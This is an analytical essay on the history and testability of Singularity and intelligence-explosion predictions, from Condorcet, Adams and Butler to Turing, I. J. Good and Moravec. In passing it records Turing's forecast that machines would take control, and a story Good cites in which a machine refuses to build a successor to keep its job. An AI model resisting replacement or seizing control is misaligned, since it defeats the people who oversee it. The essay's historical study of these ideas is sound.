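# Predictions of a technological Singularity: their history, their testability and the cost of overoptimism

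## What does "the Singularity" mean?

The technological Singularity is a predicted turning point at which technological change outruns human understanding or control. Most authors expect greater-than-human intelligence to drive it, either in machines or in people whose brains technology has improved. They disagree about what would set it off, whether it would last hours or decades, when it would come, and whether humanity would thrive afterwards or disappear. Mathematicians, science-fiction writers, engineers and philosophers have written about it, and in July 2026 Sam Altman, the head of the AI company OpenAI, said that it had arrived. Anyone checking a statement like Altman's first has to know what the speaker means by "Singularity", because evidence for one meaning can be irrelevant to another.

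Some related terms have more stable meanings. Human-level AI is a machine that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work that people do. A superintelligence is an intellect that far surpasses the best human minds in nearly every field. Recursive self-improvement is the process in which AI systems help build more capable successors, which then do the same. An intelligence explosion is a runaway rise in machine intelligence. The British mathematician I. J. Good proposed in 1965 that machines able to design better machines would set one off.

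The word "singularity" entered the subject through Stanislaw Ulam's memoir of his friend John von Neumann, a mathematician and one of the founders of computing, who died in 1957. In *John von Neumann*, Ulam (1958) mentioned a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology and the changes in how people live. These seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on in their familiar form. Later authors tend to print the sentence as von Neumann's own words, as Eden, Moor and colleagues (2012) did in *Singularity Hypotheses*, a collection of essays for and against the idea, but it is Ulam's paraphrase. He put quotation marks around another remark of von Neumann's on the same page but not around this one. The sentence gives no date or cause and does not mention intelligent machines. Ulam also recalled that most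 of von Neumann's forecasts about the Second World War were right, but that the calamity he thought extremely likely soon afterwards did not come.

*An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) listed nine meanings of the term, some of which conflict. Writers who think that technology follows an S-shaped curve place the Singularity at the curve's midpoint, where change stops speeding up and starts to slow down. Others mean a crisis caused by growing complexity, or a shift to a new form of organisation, such as humanity working as one superorganism. Few people, if any, think it plausible that progress will literally become infinite. Sandberg found that three groupings dominate, and he credited the philosopher Nick Bostrom with noticing them in 1998.

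### Three schools and their quarrels

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, published the best-known description of the three schools in 2007 on the blog of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he had founded. For each school, he separated a modest core claim from a strong one.

Accelerating change is the school of the inventor Ray Kurzweil. People expect the future to bring roughly as much change as they have seen in their own lifetimes. The school's core claim is that this intuition is wrong because technology feeds on itself, so change speeds up. Its strong claim is that technological change follows smooth curves, typically exponential ones, so forecasters can predict with fair precision when a technology such as AI will arrive.

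Yudkowsky's second name, the event horizon, comes from the boundary around a black hole, from inside which no light escapes. The core claim is that human brains have produced all technology so far, and that something smarter would make a future different in kind, stranger than most science fiction. The strong claim is that this future is absolutely unpredictable, because a person would have to be at least as intelligent as a superhuman mind to know what it will do, just as a person must play as well as Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, to know where it will move. The advocate of this view is the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge. Yudkowsky took this for the original meaning of the word and credited Vinge with coining it, but Ulam's memoir is decades older. Sandberg also found several meanings mixed together in Vinge's own essay.

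The intelligence explosion, the school of Good and of Yudkowsky himself, is based on a feedback loop. Intelligence produces technology, and if that technology can raise intelligence, the greater intelligence can produce better technology. The strong claim is that each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction. If each improvement triggered 0.9 others, a single advance would lead to nine more in total and then stop. At 1.1, improvements would continue until intelligence reached physical limits. More recently, *Three types of intelligence explosion*, from the research group Forethought, classified explosions by what AI has to improve: software alone, software and chip technology, or both of these and chip production.

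According to Yudkowsky, the core claims support one another, while the strong claims tend to contradict one another. Suppose a forecaster extends Moore's law, the doubling of computer hardware's capacity about every two years, to 2099, and smarter-than-human AI arrives before then. The forecast contradicts the strong event horizon because it predicts what superhuman minds will have built. It also contradicts the strong intelligence explosion because such minds would improve chips much faster than human engineers did, so the forecast would be far too low. Yudkowsky gave no example of a conflict between the strong event horizon and the strong intelligence explosion, but they also contradict each other, because the claim that the ascent will continue to the limits of physics is a forecast of what happens after superhuman minds arrive.

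If the horizon is real, forecasters can at most use a trend to predict when superhuman minds will arrive, and can't legitimately extend it past that date. This is awkward for Kurzweil, who predicts human-level AI in 2029 and the Singularity in 2045.

An absolute horizon is hard to defend, though. A spectator who cannot guess Deep Blue's next move can still expect it to beat an amateur. In an online debate about Vinge's idea, Finney (1998) similarly argued that ants can predict some of what humans do. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter, in *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), expected society near a singularity to become incomprehensible to present-day humans but allowed that some general aspects may stay predictable. These arguments do not support the forecast for 2099. Finney had in mind predictions from principles of selection and evolution, which might hold for minds of any ability, but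 a growth curve fitted to the work of human engineers is not that general.

### What the accounts share

Eden, Moor and their co-authors proposed in 2012 that every account of the Singularity combines acceleration with discontinuity. In *The Singularity Controversy* (2016), Eden added superintelligence, which he and his co-authors had left out of the earlier definition because they took it as implied. Ulam's sentence, to which Eden traces the modern term, contains only two of these three elements, acceleration and a break in history.

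Authors who describe acceleration choose different quantities: computations per second per dollar, economic output, intelligence, or the energy that flows through each gram of a system. These need not grow at the same rate. Hutter, for example, gave a doubling time of about a year and a half for computing power and quoted the economist Robin Hanson's figure of fifteen years for world output. Rapid growth in computing power is therefore weak evidence about the economy, and even weaker evidence about intelligence, which has no agreed unit.

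Eden thought that authors who described the Singularity as a discontinuity had black holes in mind more than mathematics. At the centre of a black hole, quantities such as density become infinite or lose their meaning, much as an IQ score would lose its meaning for a superintelligence. Hutter preferred the mathematical sense. He reserved "singularity" for infinite change in finite time and used "intelligence explosion" for a rapid rise far beyond the human level. By his definitions, an explosion can happen without a singularity, and he thought that physics probably rules out a singularity. The physicist Eric Chaisson rejects the discontinuity but accepts acceleration and expects superintelligence. He sees no reason to think this step more important, on a cosmic scale, than the earlier steps by which complex systems emerged.

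The three ingredients do not specify whose intelligence is involved. Eden distinguished a machine singularity, in which artificial minds surpass people and may threaten their existence, from a human singularity, in which enhanced people merge with technology and overcome disease and ageing. Authors usually describe machine superintelligence as a danger and human enhancement as salvation, so two people can argue about "the Singularity" while picturing opposite futures. The two versions also require different evidence, since progress in AI software shows little about whether anyone can enhance a brain. Hutter doubted that the human version would last, because the artificial part of an augmented brain could keep growing while the biological part could not, until the person was in effect a machine.

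### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

"Accelerating" is also ambiguous, because it can mean growing by more units each time or by a higher percentage. A quantity that goes from 1 to 2 and then from 2 to 4 accelerates only in the first sense. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, pointed out that the same is true of exponential growth. Its percentage rate and doubling time are constant. In hyperbolic growth, the percentage rate rises with size, so the doubling times shrink. In the table, both kinds of growth start at size 1 and take ten years to double for the first time.

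| Size reached | Exponential: length of the doubling | Exponential: year | Hyperbolic: length of the doubling | Hyperbolic: year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 years | 10 | 10 years | 10 |
| 4 | 10 years | 20 | 5 years | 15 |
| 8 | 10 years | 30 | 2.5 years | 17.5 |
| 16 | 10 years | 40 | 1.25 years | 18.75 |
| 1,024 | 10 years | 100 | 1 week | 19.98 |

A quantity that doubles every ten years is finite on every date, because only finitely many doublings can happen before then. But if each doubling takes half as long as the one before, the doublings take 10 + 5 + 2.5 + 1.25 + ... years, which add up to 20. Infinitely many doublings then fit into the first 20 years, and the formula reaches infinity in year 20, a date called the finite-time singularity.

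Exponential growth follows dx/dt = kx, where x is the quantity and k is a constant. The hyperbolic column follows dx/dt = kx², whose solution is x(t) = x₀/(1 − kx₀t), where x₀ is the starting size. The denominator reaches zero at t = 1/(kx₀), which is 20 years for x₀ = 1 and k = 0.05, and x becomes infinite. The same happens at some finite time with any power of x above 1. Even if the first doubling took 10 years and each later one took just 10 percent less time than the one before, x would become infinite in year 100.

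Shrinking doubling times don't guarantee that growth reaches infinity in a finite time, however. Doublings of 10, 5, 3.3 and 2.5 years (ten divided by 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on) keep getting shorter, but their sum has no upper limit. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) showed that a double exponential, which has this in-between kind of growth, outruns every exponential but never reaches infinity.

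The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a simple mechanism for hyperbolic growth in 1985. Suppose that computing speed doubles with every two years of research, and that AI researchers running on those computers take over the work. The first doubling takes two years. The researchers then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on, with infinitely many doublings completed within four years. Ord noted that this model leaves out the increasing labour and capital that Moore's law has needed, and the time it takes to manufacture a new generation of chips. If manufacturing or anything else sets a fixed minimum time for each round of improvement, only finitely many rounds fit before any given date, so growth can be very fast but cannot reach infinity.

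Ord doubted that anyone in the field expects a real infinity. A formula with a finite-time singularity must fail by that date, which leaves open what will happen instead. The formula may still describe the years before then well, which is why Sandberg defended such models against economists who rule them out in advance. Sandberg also noted that exponential growth must eventually slow for anything that needs room, because even a civilisation spreading at the speed of light could reach a volume that grows only with the cube of time.

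The growth curve an author chooses also changes how much they have to prove. Thorstad calculates that intelligence would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold if it grew by 2 percent a year, and twenty years if it doubled every two years. In one of Bostrom's models, where growth is hyperbolic, intelligence increases a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

### Four kinds of claim

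Authors define "the Singularity" differently, and they also make different logical kinds of claims about it. A fair test of one kind of claim can be useless for another.

A dated prediction gives a time by which something will happen. Vinge (1993), in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, wrote that "within thirty years" people would have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence. That sets a deadline of 2023, so anyone can check the prediction against the technology of that year. A missed deadline shows that the date was wrong, but not that the predicted event will never happen.

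Good's argument is conditional. If a machine surpasses every human in every intellectual activity, then it also surpasses them at designing machines, so it can design still better ones and an intelligence explosion follows. The argument includes no date, so missed deadlines don't count against it. A critic has to dispute that the explosion would follow from such a machine, for example by arguing, as Thorstad did, that good ideas become harder to find as a field advances, so each improvement takes more effort than the last.

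Trend extrapolation extends a measured curve into the future. Eden and colleagues set out the usual version, which they called the Argument from Acceleration, in four steps: technological progress has long been accelerating; there are good reasons to expect the acceleration to last at least several more decades; if it does, it will radically transform bodies, minds, societies and economies; so the transformation is likely. Critics mostly dispute the second step. The physicist Theodore Modis argued that technological progress always levels off after a period of apparent acceleration. The early part of an S-shaped curve looks almost exactly like an exponential, so a good fit to past data cannot show whether the acceleration will last. The third step deserves as much suspicion, because it draws a conclusion about human life from a curve that usually measures computers.

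Some statements express a hope in the form of a forecast. "Technology will free humanity from ageing and death" includes no measure or date, so no observation could count against it. The same hope becomes a dated prediction if someone specifies, for example, that average life expectancy in Japan will pass 120 years by 2045. Authors move between these kinds of statement within a few lines. In his abstract, Vinge sets a thirty-year deadline, then states that the human era will end "shortly after", which has no deadline, and then asks whether people can guide events.

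## What did people expect of technology before there were computers?

The hopes people attach to the Singularity are older than the computer. Between about 1790 and 1957, writers promised much longer lives, an end to work, the resurrection of the dead and successors more capable than humanity. They expected very different forces to bring these about, and few gave a date that anyone could check.

### Progress without a limit

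The French mathematician Nicolas de Condorcet wrote his *Sketch for a Historical Picture of the Progress of the Human Mind* while hiding from arrest during the Reign of Terror. He died in prison in 1794, and the book came out the next year. He believed that "nature has fixed no limits to our hopes". In the last chapter, *Future Progress of Man*, he hoped for equality between nations, more equality within each nation, and the improvement of human beings themselves. He expected medicine to end contagious disease and people to live longer and longer, though not forever.

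Condorcet expected progress to come from science and education, which would speed each other up. Advances in science make it possible to teach more in less time, so each generation of students starts from a higher point. He thought a young man leaving school in the 1790s might know more mathematics than Newton had. Wider schooling would also produce more researchers, since even in the most enlightened countries barely one talented person in fifty received the necessary instruction. He anticipated the objection that knowledge would eventually grow too large for any mind to hold. He replied that as facts pile up, people find general laws that summarise them, so the same brain can deal with more.

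Condorcet called all this "perfectibility", which sounds like a promise of perfection. Keith Michael Baker, who translated the chapter in 2004, usually found "betterment" closer to the meaning. Condorcet also distinguished two senses of "indefinite" improvement. Suppose people live 40 years on average. If each century closes half the remaining gap to 100, the average rises to 70, then 85, then 92.5, and never reaches 100. If each century adds ten years instead, the average eventually passes any given number. Condorcet admitted that nobody knew which kind of law applied to human life.

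He gave no date for any of these improvements, but he wrote in the introduction to *Progress of the Human Mind* (1955 English edition) that progress would never reverse unless a cataclysm struck the earth. A long decline in knowledge or life expectancy without such a disaster would therefore count against this prediction, though he didn't say how long the decline would have to last. His political forecasts were easier to check. He expected the whole New World to become independent soon, and most of Latin America was independent by 1825.

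Prasad (2019), in *Nicolas de Condorcet and the First Intelligence Explosion Hypothesis*, argued that Condorcet was the first person to model an intelligence explosion mathematically. The model is the jury theorem of 1785. Suppose that n people, where n is odd, vote on whether a statement is true, and that each of them independently has a probability p of being right. The majority is right with probability

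P = Σ C(n,k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k above n/2,

where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k people out of n. If p is 0.6, one person is right 60 percent of the time, a majority of 11 people about 75 percent, and a majority of 101 about 98 percent. As n grows, P approaches 1, which Prasad calls "Condorcet's singularity". Better collective decisions would then improve education, which raises p, and health, which raises n.

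Prasad makes a good case that Condorcet described a self-reinforcing loop, but the theorem does not imply an explosion. P can never exceed 1, and the gains shrink as it gets closer. After the first 101 voters, adding a million more raises P by only two percentage points. If p is below one half, adding voters makes the majority less likely to be right. The acceleration has to come from the link between decisions and schooling, which Condorcet described in words but not in an equation. Prasad also uses "intelligence explosion" for any theory in which accelerating knowledge radically changes humanity, which is much broader than Good's idea of machines that design better machines.

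### A paradise due in 1843

In 1833 J. A. Etzler, a German-born inventor, published *The paradise within the reach of all men, without labour* in Pittsburgh. He promised to show how to create a paradise within ten years. Everyone would live in a palace without working or paying for anything. People would travel 1,000 miles in a day, cross the ocean on floating islands with gardens, and live far longer than usual. The power would come from wind, tides, waves and sunlight.

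Etzler supported the promise with a calculation that assumed 100 square feet of sail would catch one horsepower on average. This was cautious, since Dutch windmills needed only about 60 square feet. A wall of sails 200 feet high and a mile long, which he rounded to 5,000 feet, would yield 10,000 horsepower. That equals the work of 100,000 men, or of 200,000 because men have to rest. With one such wall for each of the globe's 200 million square miles, oceans included, wind could do the work of 40 trillion men. Etzler put the world's workforce at 500 million, so wind could do 80,000 times as much work as all of them together.

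Etzler's multiplication is right, and his conclusion can hold despite large errors in the inputs. If the total is a hundred times too high, wind still offers 800 times the labour of everyone alive. He also saw that wind is irregular and proposed to store its power. His mistake was to treat everything except the supply of power as a detail. "Machineries are but tools", he wrote, so once the power existed, someone would find a way to apply it. But people had to design, test and build those machines all over the world within the ten years, and his calculation did not cover how long that would take.

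Nothing like the paradise existed in 1843, but Etzler's followers in England later built one of his machines. The historian Steven Stoll describes the trial in *The Great Delusion*. The "Satellite" was supposed to plough, sow, harvest, fell trees and dig canals, powered by a reservoir that twelve windmills kept full. The mechanic who built it made it about half the planned length, left out the reservoir and windmills, and pulled it with a steam engine on a 600-foot rope. On 22 September 1845, about 800 people came to a field near Oxford to watch. The machine moved at less than three miles per hour and ploughed eighty acres in three days.

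The members of Etzler's society argued for years about what this result meant. His partner called it a success. Those who had hoped for a miracle put their faith in the colony that the society was planning in Venezuela, where disease and hunger later killed many of the settlers. The trial could not have settled much, because a steam engine dragging a small plough did not test whether windmills could replace human labour. While Etzler's followers waited for wind power, coal was already delivering the fast travel he had promised. The spectators had seen locomotives run at forty miles per hour, fast enough to cover almost 1,000 miles in a day.

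### Evolution and the successors of humanity

Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* (1859) gave such predictions a new model. Less than four years later Samuel Butler, an English sheep farmer in New Zealand and later a novelist, wrote a letter to a Christchurch newspaper under the name Cellarius. *Darwin Among the Machines* described machines as a new kingdom of life that was developing far faster than animals or plants. Butler argued that human choice shaped machines as natural selection shaped animals. He wrote that the watch had descended from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century and might one day drive clocks to extinction. In his view, people were creating their own successors by giving machines the power to regulate themselves, and these successors would keep humans much as humans keep horses and dogs.

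Butler expected this "in the course of ages" and called it simply a question of time. He saw one large gap in the analogy, since machines could not reproduce without human help, but he thought they might eventually learn to. The letter is partly a joke, with its talk of a fertile union between two steam engines, but its ending shows how an argument can become immune to evidence. Butler called for the destruction of every machine, and he took any objection that this was impossible as proof that the machines had already enslaved humanity. He described no observation that would show they had not.

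The Moscow librarian Nikolai Fedorov, who died in 1903, wanted people to take over from nature. In *The Philosophy of the Common Task*, which his followers published from 1906, he argued that the living had a duty to resurrect all their ancestors. Scientists would gather and reassemble the scattered particles of the dead, and the growing population would settle other planets. Fedorov was a devout Orthodox Christian, but he thought people should carry out the resurrection themselves instead of waiting for a miracle. Since he was describing a duty, he had no reason to predict a date, and a failure to carry it out would only show that people had neglected it. The plan does assume that the remains of the dead still hold enough information to rebuild them. Evidence that this information is gone would count against his method, though perhaps not against the duty.

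The British biologist J. B. S. Haldane was more willing to give numbers. In *Daedalus*, a 1923 lecture in Cambridge, he allowed 120 years for chemists to produce a complete synthetic diet on a commercial scale. He also suggested that in four hundred years rows of windmills might supply England's power and store the surplus as hydrogen. Etzler had allowed ten years for a similar scheme. Haldane's most famous forecast was ectogenesis, the growth of babies outside the body. He presented it as an essay by a student 150 years in the future, for whom the first such child had been born in 1951. No such child was born that year, but the date comes from a piece of fiction, so it is hard to tell how much of the essay Haldane would have defended.

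J. D. Bernal, a physicist who admired *Daedalus*, went much further in *The World, the Flesh and the Devil* (1929). He knew how easily wishes get into forecasts, and began the book with the sentence "There are two futures, the future of desire and the future of fate". In his forecast, people would live in hollow globes in space, ten miles across. After a long ordinary youth, a person would exchange the body for a cylinder that kept the brain alive and connected it to artificial senses and limbs, and later to other brains. Unaltered humans might remain on earth in a kind of well-managed zoo, an outcome close to Butler's. Experiments could refute some of Bernal's claims, such as that a brain can go on working without its body, but he gave no timetable for the sequence as a whole.

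Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a French Jesuit and palaeontologist, described evolution as a movement towards greater complexity and consciousness in *The Phenomenon of Man*. The book appeared in 1955, after his death, because the Church had refused him permission to publish it. He thought that human thought had already formed a new layer around the earth, which he called the noosphere. Perhaps after millions of years, minds would unite at the Omega Point, which he identified with God. He considered whether a catastrophe might end humanity first, the one outcome that would clearly have refuted his prediction, although nobody would have been left to observe it. He ruled this out because he believed evolution could not have come so far only to fail.

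Julian Huxley, a British evolutionary biologist who later wrote the introduction to the English translation of Teilhard's book, also thought evolution had a direction, but he did not think the outcome was guaranteed. "The human species can, if it wishes, transcend itself", he wrote in his essay "Transhumanism" (1957). He proposed to achieve this through scientific study of human possibilities, better education and social conditions, and control of population growth. He set no date, and the words "if it wishes" make the claim very hard to test, because if humanity stays as it is, a believer can always answer that people did not want the change enough.

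### Henry Adams calculates a date

Half a century before Huxley's essay, the American historian Henry Adams tried to quantify the acceleration of history. In *A Law of Acceleration* (1904), a chapter of his autobiography, he measured progress by the power that people obtained from coal. He estimated that this power had doubled every ten years from 1840 to 1900. Because this growth was exponential, it gave him no end date.

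Six doublings multiply the power by 64. By Adams's account, people had meanwhile learned to get three to four times as much power out of each ton of coal, so the tonnage must have grown only 16 to 21 times, doubling every 14 or 15 years. The rest of the growth in power came from better engines, and that part could not continue indefinitely, because no engine can get more work out of coal than the energy the coal contains.

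Adams offered ocean steamers as a check. In 1905 a passenger could cross the Atlantic on a steamer of 30,000 horsepower. Halving this every ten years gives 234 horsepower for 1835, which he thought accurate enough. The arithmetic is correct, but he didn't compare the result with the engine of any real ship of 1835, so it illustrates the rule but isn't evidence for it. He had no figures for the years before 1820. For the eighteenth century he was prepared to assume a doubling time of fifty years or twenty-five, since "theory may assume what it likes".

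He did make a testable forecast that, at this rate of progress, every American alive in 2000 would know how to control unlimited power. Ten more doublings would have multiplied the power in use by 1,024 over the twentieth century, but the world's energy consumption grew only about tenfold. Better engines cannot account for the remaining hundredfold difference, because the steam engines of 1900 already turned more than one percent of their fuel's energy into work, which left room for less than a hundredfold improvement.

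In his second attempt, "The Rule of Phase Applied to History", Adams predicted that thought would reach "the limit of its possibilities in the year 1921". He finished the essay on 1 January 1909, and his brother Brooks published it after his death in *The Degradation of the Democratic Dogma* (1919). Adams borrowed the idea of phases from physical chemistry and argued that human thought passes abruptly from one form to the next, as ice becomes water and water becomes steam. He supposed that each phase moves at the square of the previous phase's speed and lasts for the square root of its length in years. A Religious Phase of 90,000 years had led to a Mechanical Phase of 300 years, from 1600 to 1900. An Electric Phase would follow for √300, or about 17.5, years, and then an Ethereal Phase for √17.5, or about 4, years.

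The figures are right apart from some rounding (√300 is 17.3). If the Mechanical Phase lasted L years and ended in year E, the limit falls in the year E + √L + √√L. Adams discussed other dates for the start and end of the phase. He wrote that the Renaissance change of thought could date from anywhere between 1500 and 1700, that a physicist might regard the Mechanical Phase as over by about 1870, and that others might want to extend it by a hundred years.

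| Mechanical Phase | Its length | Electric Phase | Ethereal Phase | Limit of thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1600–1900 | 300 years | 17.3 years | 4.2 years | 1921 |
| 1500–1900 | 400 years | 20.0 years | 4.5 years | 1924 |
| 1700–1900 | 200 years | 14.1 years | 3.8 years | 1918 |
| 1600–1870 | 270 years | 16.4 years | 4.1 years | 1890 |
| 1600–2000 | 400 years | 20.0 years | 4.5 years | 2024 |

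Moving the start of the phase by two centuries changes the predicted date by less than seven years, but moving its end by one century changes it by 103 years. The prediction therefore amounts to "a little over twenty years after the Mechanical Phase ended", with the end date chosen by the historian. Adams thought that the extra century made a negligible difference. It lengthens the last phase by only about four months, but it moves the predicted date to about 2025, by his own estimate. That date falls in the middle of the rise of AI, but this is little evidence for the rule, because an earlier end to the Mechanical Phase gives 1890, nineteen years before he finished the essay.

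A worse problem with the square root is that the result depends on the unit of time, which could not be true of a real law of history. Three hundred years are 3,600 months. The square root of 3,600 is 60, so the next phase lasts 60 months, or five years. The one after that lasts about eight months, and the limit comes in 1905. In centuries, the phases last 3, then 1.73, then 1.32, and the limit moves to about 2205.

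The formula also doesn't give an end date. Adams got one because he stopped after taking two square roots. If he had continued after the Ethereal Phase, the next phases would have lasted about 2.0, 1.4, 1.2 and 1.1 years. Repeated square roots approach 1 and never go below it, so the phases would continue forever, each lasting at least a year, with no finite-time singularity.

He was also vague about what would happen at the limit. Thought might settle into a long stationary period, or people might gain control of cosmic forces. Since either outcome would fit his prediction, it's unclear what anyone should have looked for in 1921. If he meant that physics would run out of new ideas, his date was too early, because physicists worked out quantum mechanics in 1925 and 1926.

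Readers may take all this too literally. Burich (1987) argued that historians have misread Adams's mixture of science and history, partly because they missed his love of paradox. Adams left the formula to physicists, who were to try new values if his did not fit the facts. That makes him more open to correction than Butler or Teilhard, but allowing new values after every failure makes the formula hard to test.

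### From providence to curves

People's reasons for expecting a transformation changed more than their hopes did. Stoll traces part of the change through the word "progress". After John Bunyan's *The Pilgrim's Progress* (1678), it could mean a soul's journey to heaven. Enlightenment writers applied the idea of a journey to wealth and knowledge, which have no natural destination. By 1840 Edward Everett, the governor of Massachusetts, could declare of art and science that "there is no goal; and there can be no pause". Unlike the earlier belief in providence, belief in endless progress doesn't involve a particular final event that could fail to arrive.

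Evolution gave later writers a precedent for thinking that a successor to humanity could arise naturally, since new forms of life had repeatedly overtaken old ones. But evolution had taken ages, so it gave no reason to expect the successor in any particular century. Forecasters could get a date by extrapolating a measured curve, and the error in their forecasts could then be measured, as it could for Adams's forecast about energy.

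Older frameworks remained in use alongside newer ones. Fedorov and Teilhard both kept a Christian ending in their accounts of the future, and critics who call the Singularity a religious idea can point to them. Adams had drawn his curves before Haldane, Bernal and Huxley wrote, but none of the three based a forecast on them. Curves that predicted dates became common only when computers provided a quantity easier to measure than "thought", and Kurzweil's are the best known.

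## Who first predicted an intelligence explosion, and for when?

I. J. Good was probably the first scientist to explain how an intelligence explosion would work. He did so in a lecture at IBM in December 1958, where he guessed that the machine to start it was about twenty years away. He didn't present the idea as new. He later cited his own 1951 book review, and he remarked that people seldom made the point outside science fiction. Alan Turing, Good's wartime superior in breaking German naval codes, also predicted in 1951 that machines would take control, but he did not base this on machines designing better machines.

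### Turing's two forecasts

In "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" (1950), Turing proposed a game in which a questioner exchanges typed messages with a person and a computer and tries to tell which is which. He believed that in about fifty years, computers with about a billion bits of storage would play it so well that an average questioner would have no more than a 70 percent chance of identifying the machine after five minutes. Since guessing gives a 50 percent chance, a computer could meet this standard and still be far from human-level AI.

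Turing supported the date with arithmetic about programming. Estimates of the brain's storage ran from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ bits, and he would have been surprised if playing the game required more than 10⁹. He could write about a thousand bits of program a day. At that pace, sixty people working every day for fifty years would write about 1.1 billion bits (60 × 1,000 × 365 × 50). The calculation shows that people could write a program of that size by 2000, but Turing was guessing that it would be good enough, and the figure of 70 percent was also a guess. He wanted a faster method, and suggested building a machine like a child's mind and teaching it.

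In his 1951 talk "Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory", Turing went much further but gave no date. He expected that machines, once they could think, would soon outstrip people, because they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. He concluded that people should expect machines to take control at some stage, as in *Erewhon*, the novel in which Samuel Butler developed his ideas about the evolution of machines.

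### Good's argument

The published lecture *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959) contains the feedback loop that Turing left out. Once a machine is good enough, people can use it to design a better one, and "an 'explosion' will clearly occur". Later authors quote the version in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965). Good called a machine "ultraintelligent" if it far surpassed every person in all intellectual activities, including machine design, and wrote that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. He added that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

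A machine that surpasses every person would not necessarily be able to design better machines. Good's definition compares the machine with any single person, but a large community of engineers would have built it, each relying on the others' work. The machine could outperform each of them and still be worse than all of them together at designing its successor. Good could have answered that people would build many copies, but then the explosion depends on how much the copies cost and how well they cooperate. An explosion also requires that the gains not shrink from one generation to the next, and Good's word "unquestionably" doesn't show that they wouldn't.

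Good dealt with some other objections. In one science-fiction story, a machine refuses to design a better one because it doesn't want to lose its job. Good replied that such a machine could still improve itself by acquiring new equipment. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962), he considered whether brains above a certain size might become impossible to organise, as some businesses do. He thought it more likely than not that machine intelligence has no ceiling near the human level. If there was one, he hoped that specially bred human geniuses would produce an explosion of science and might then remove the ceiling.

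Good also had to explain how anyone would build the first ultraintelligent machine. The computing pioneer B. V. Bowden had said on television that a machine with human intelligence would be pointless, since people can produce human brains more cheaply by having children. Good agreed that such a machine would be uneconomical, but thought it "fairly probable" that twice the money would buy ultraintelligence. In his 1962 essay, he argued that because evolution took billions of years to produce a human baby, and only about a million of those years involved human forms, the main problem is to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with a baby's intelligence would then cost many times more, but going from an ordinary baby to the baby Newton would add only a small percentage. The timing of evolution is some evidence that the last steps are small, but it can't show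 what they would cost an engineer, because natural selection was not directed at producing Newton.

In 1959 Good expected the transition to be short, because he thought no artificial brain would be really useful until it was near a critical size. The world would then pass quickly from having no very good machines to having a great many. He therefore valued AI programs on ordinary computers, which he expected to lengthen the transition and give people time to adapt.

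### How Good's dates moved

Good gave at least four forecasts in eleven years. The last appeared in *Some future social repercussions of computers* (Good, 1970), where he also proposed founding an association to deal with the dangers of such machines. The date of that forecast comes from a study of old AI forecasts by Muehlhauser (2016), a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy.

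| Published | What Good predicted | When | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1959 | A "really useful" artificial brain | 20 years, multiplied or divided by 1.5: 1972 to 1989 | 13 to 30 |
| 1962 | Machines that redesign themselves and transform science | 1978 | 16 |
| 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine | More probable than not by the end of the century | Up to 35 |
| 1970 | An ultraintelligent machine | About 1994, plus or minus 10: 1984 to 2004 | 14 to 34 |

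In the eight years from 1962 to 1970, the central predicted date moved sixteen years later. The 1965 statement is compatible with all the others because it is much weaker. It gives only a probability above one half, so even if a century passed without an ultraintelligent machine, that would not strictly refute it.

Good acknowledged that his dates had little basis. In 1959 he listed reasons for optimism, such as electronic parts that might work a million times faster than neurons within ten years, and the advantage of intelligent design over wasteful evolution. Against these he set the huge number of neurons in the human cortex. None of these reasons yields his figure of twenty years, which he called "my own guess". He also made the estimate conditional on success within a hundred years, which he thought more likely than not. In 1962 he introduced the date with "for what it is worth", though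 he calculated the accompanying cost, between about $50 million and $5 billion, from the number of neurons and their connections. He described his 1965 conclusions as mainly his opinions.

In those conclusions, Good also wrote that the machine would probably contain a very large artificial neural network, learn by reward and punishment, and be very good with language. His date was decades too early, but his description fits the AI systems of the 2020s well, apart from the tiny radio transmitters he thought might link the artificial neurons.

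### Moravec reads the date off the hardware

Other pioneers, including Herbert Simon and Marvin Minsky, had also expected rapid success, but by the mid-1970s most AI researchers had become wary of such forecasts. Muehlhauser examined a collection of predictions that includes only three of human-level AI published between 1971 and 1992. All three extrapolated the growth of computing power until it matched an estimate for the brain. Two were by Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher.

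Moravec described his method in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1976), which he revised in 1978. He first estimated, in two ways, how much faster the brain was than the PDP-10, the standard computer in AI research.

Moravec's first method used vision. The optic nerve has about a million fibres. He assumed that the visual system applies about a thousand simple operations, such as detecting edges, to each image and handles ten images a second. That makes 10,000 operations a second, each on a million-point image. The PDP-10 needed 160 seconds for one such operation, so the visual system was 10,000 × 160, or 1.6 million, times as fast.

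Moravec also estimated the nervous system's computing power from its number of neurons. If 40 billion neurons can each switch on or off every thousandth of a second, they handle 40 trillion bits a second. He put the PDP-10 at about 8.5 million bits a second and the ratio at about a million, although his figures give nearly five million. His two results are close, but both depend on rough assumptions. In the first, he assumed that the deeper layers of the visual system compute as intensively as the retina. In the second, he counted every change the neurons could make, whether or not it does anything useful.

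The cost of an electronic switch had fallen tenfold every five years, and Moravec extended this trend. In 1978, a million dollars bought about a thousand small computers, each somewhat weaker than a PDP-10. Matching the brain for that money required prices to fall another thousandfold, which would take fifteen years at the usual rate. Moravec expected a boom in microprocessors to cut prices a hundredfold in the first five years, so he estimated ten years instead, which put human equivalence "within reach" around 1988.

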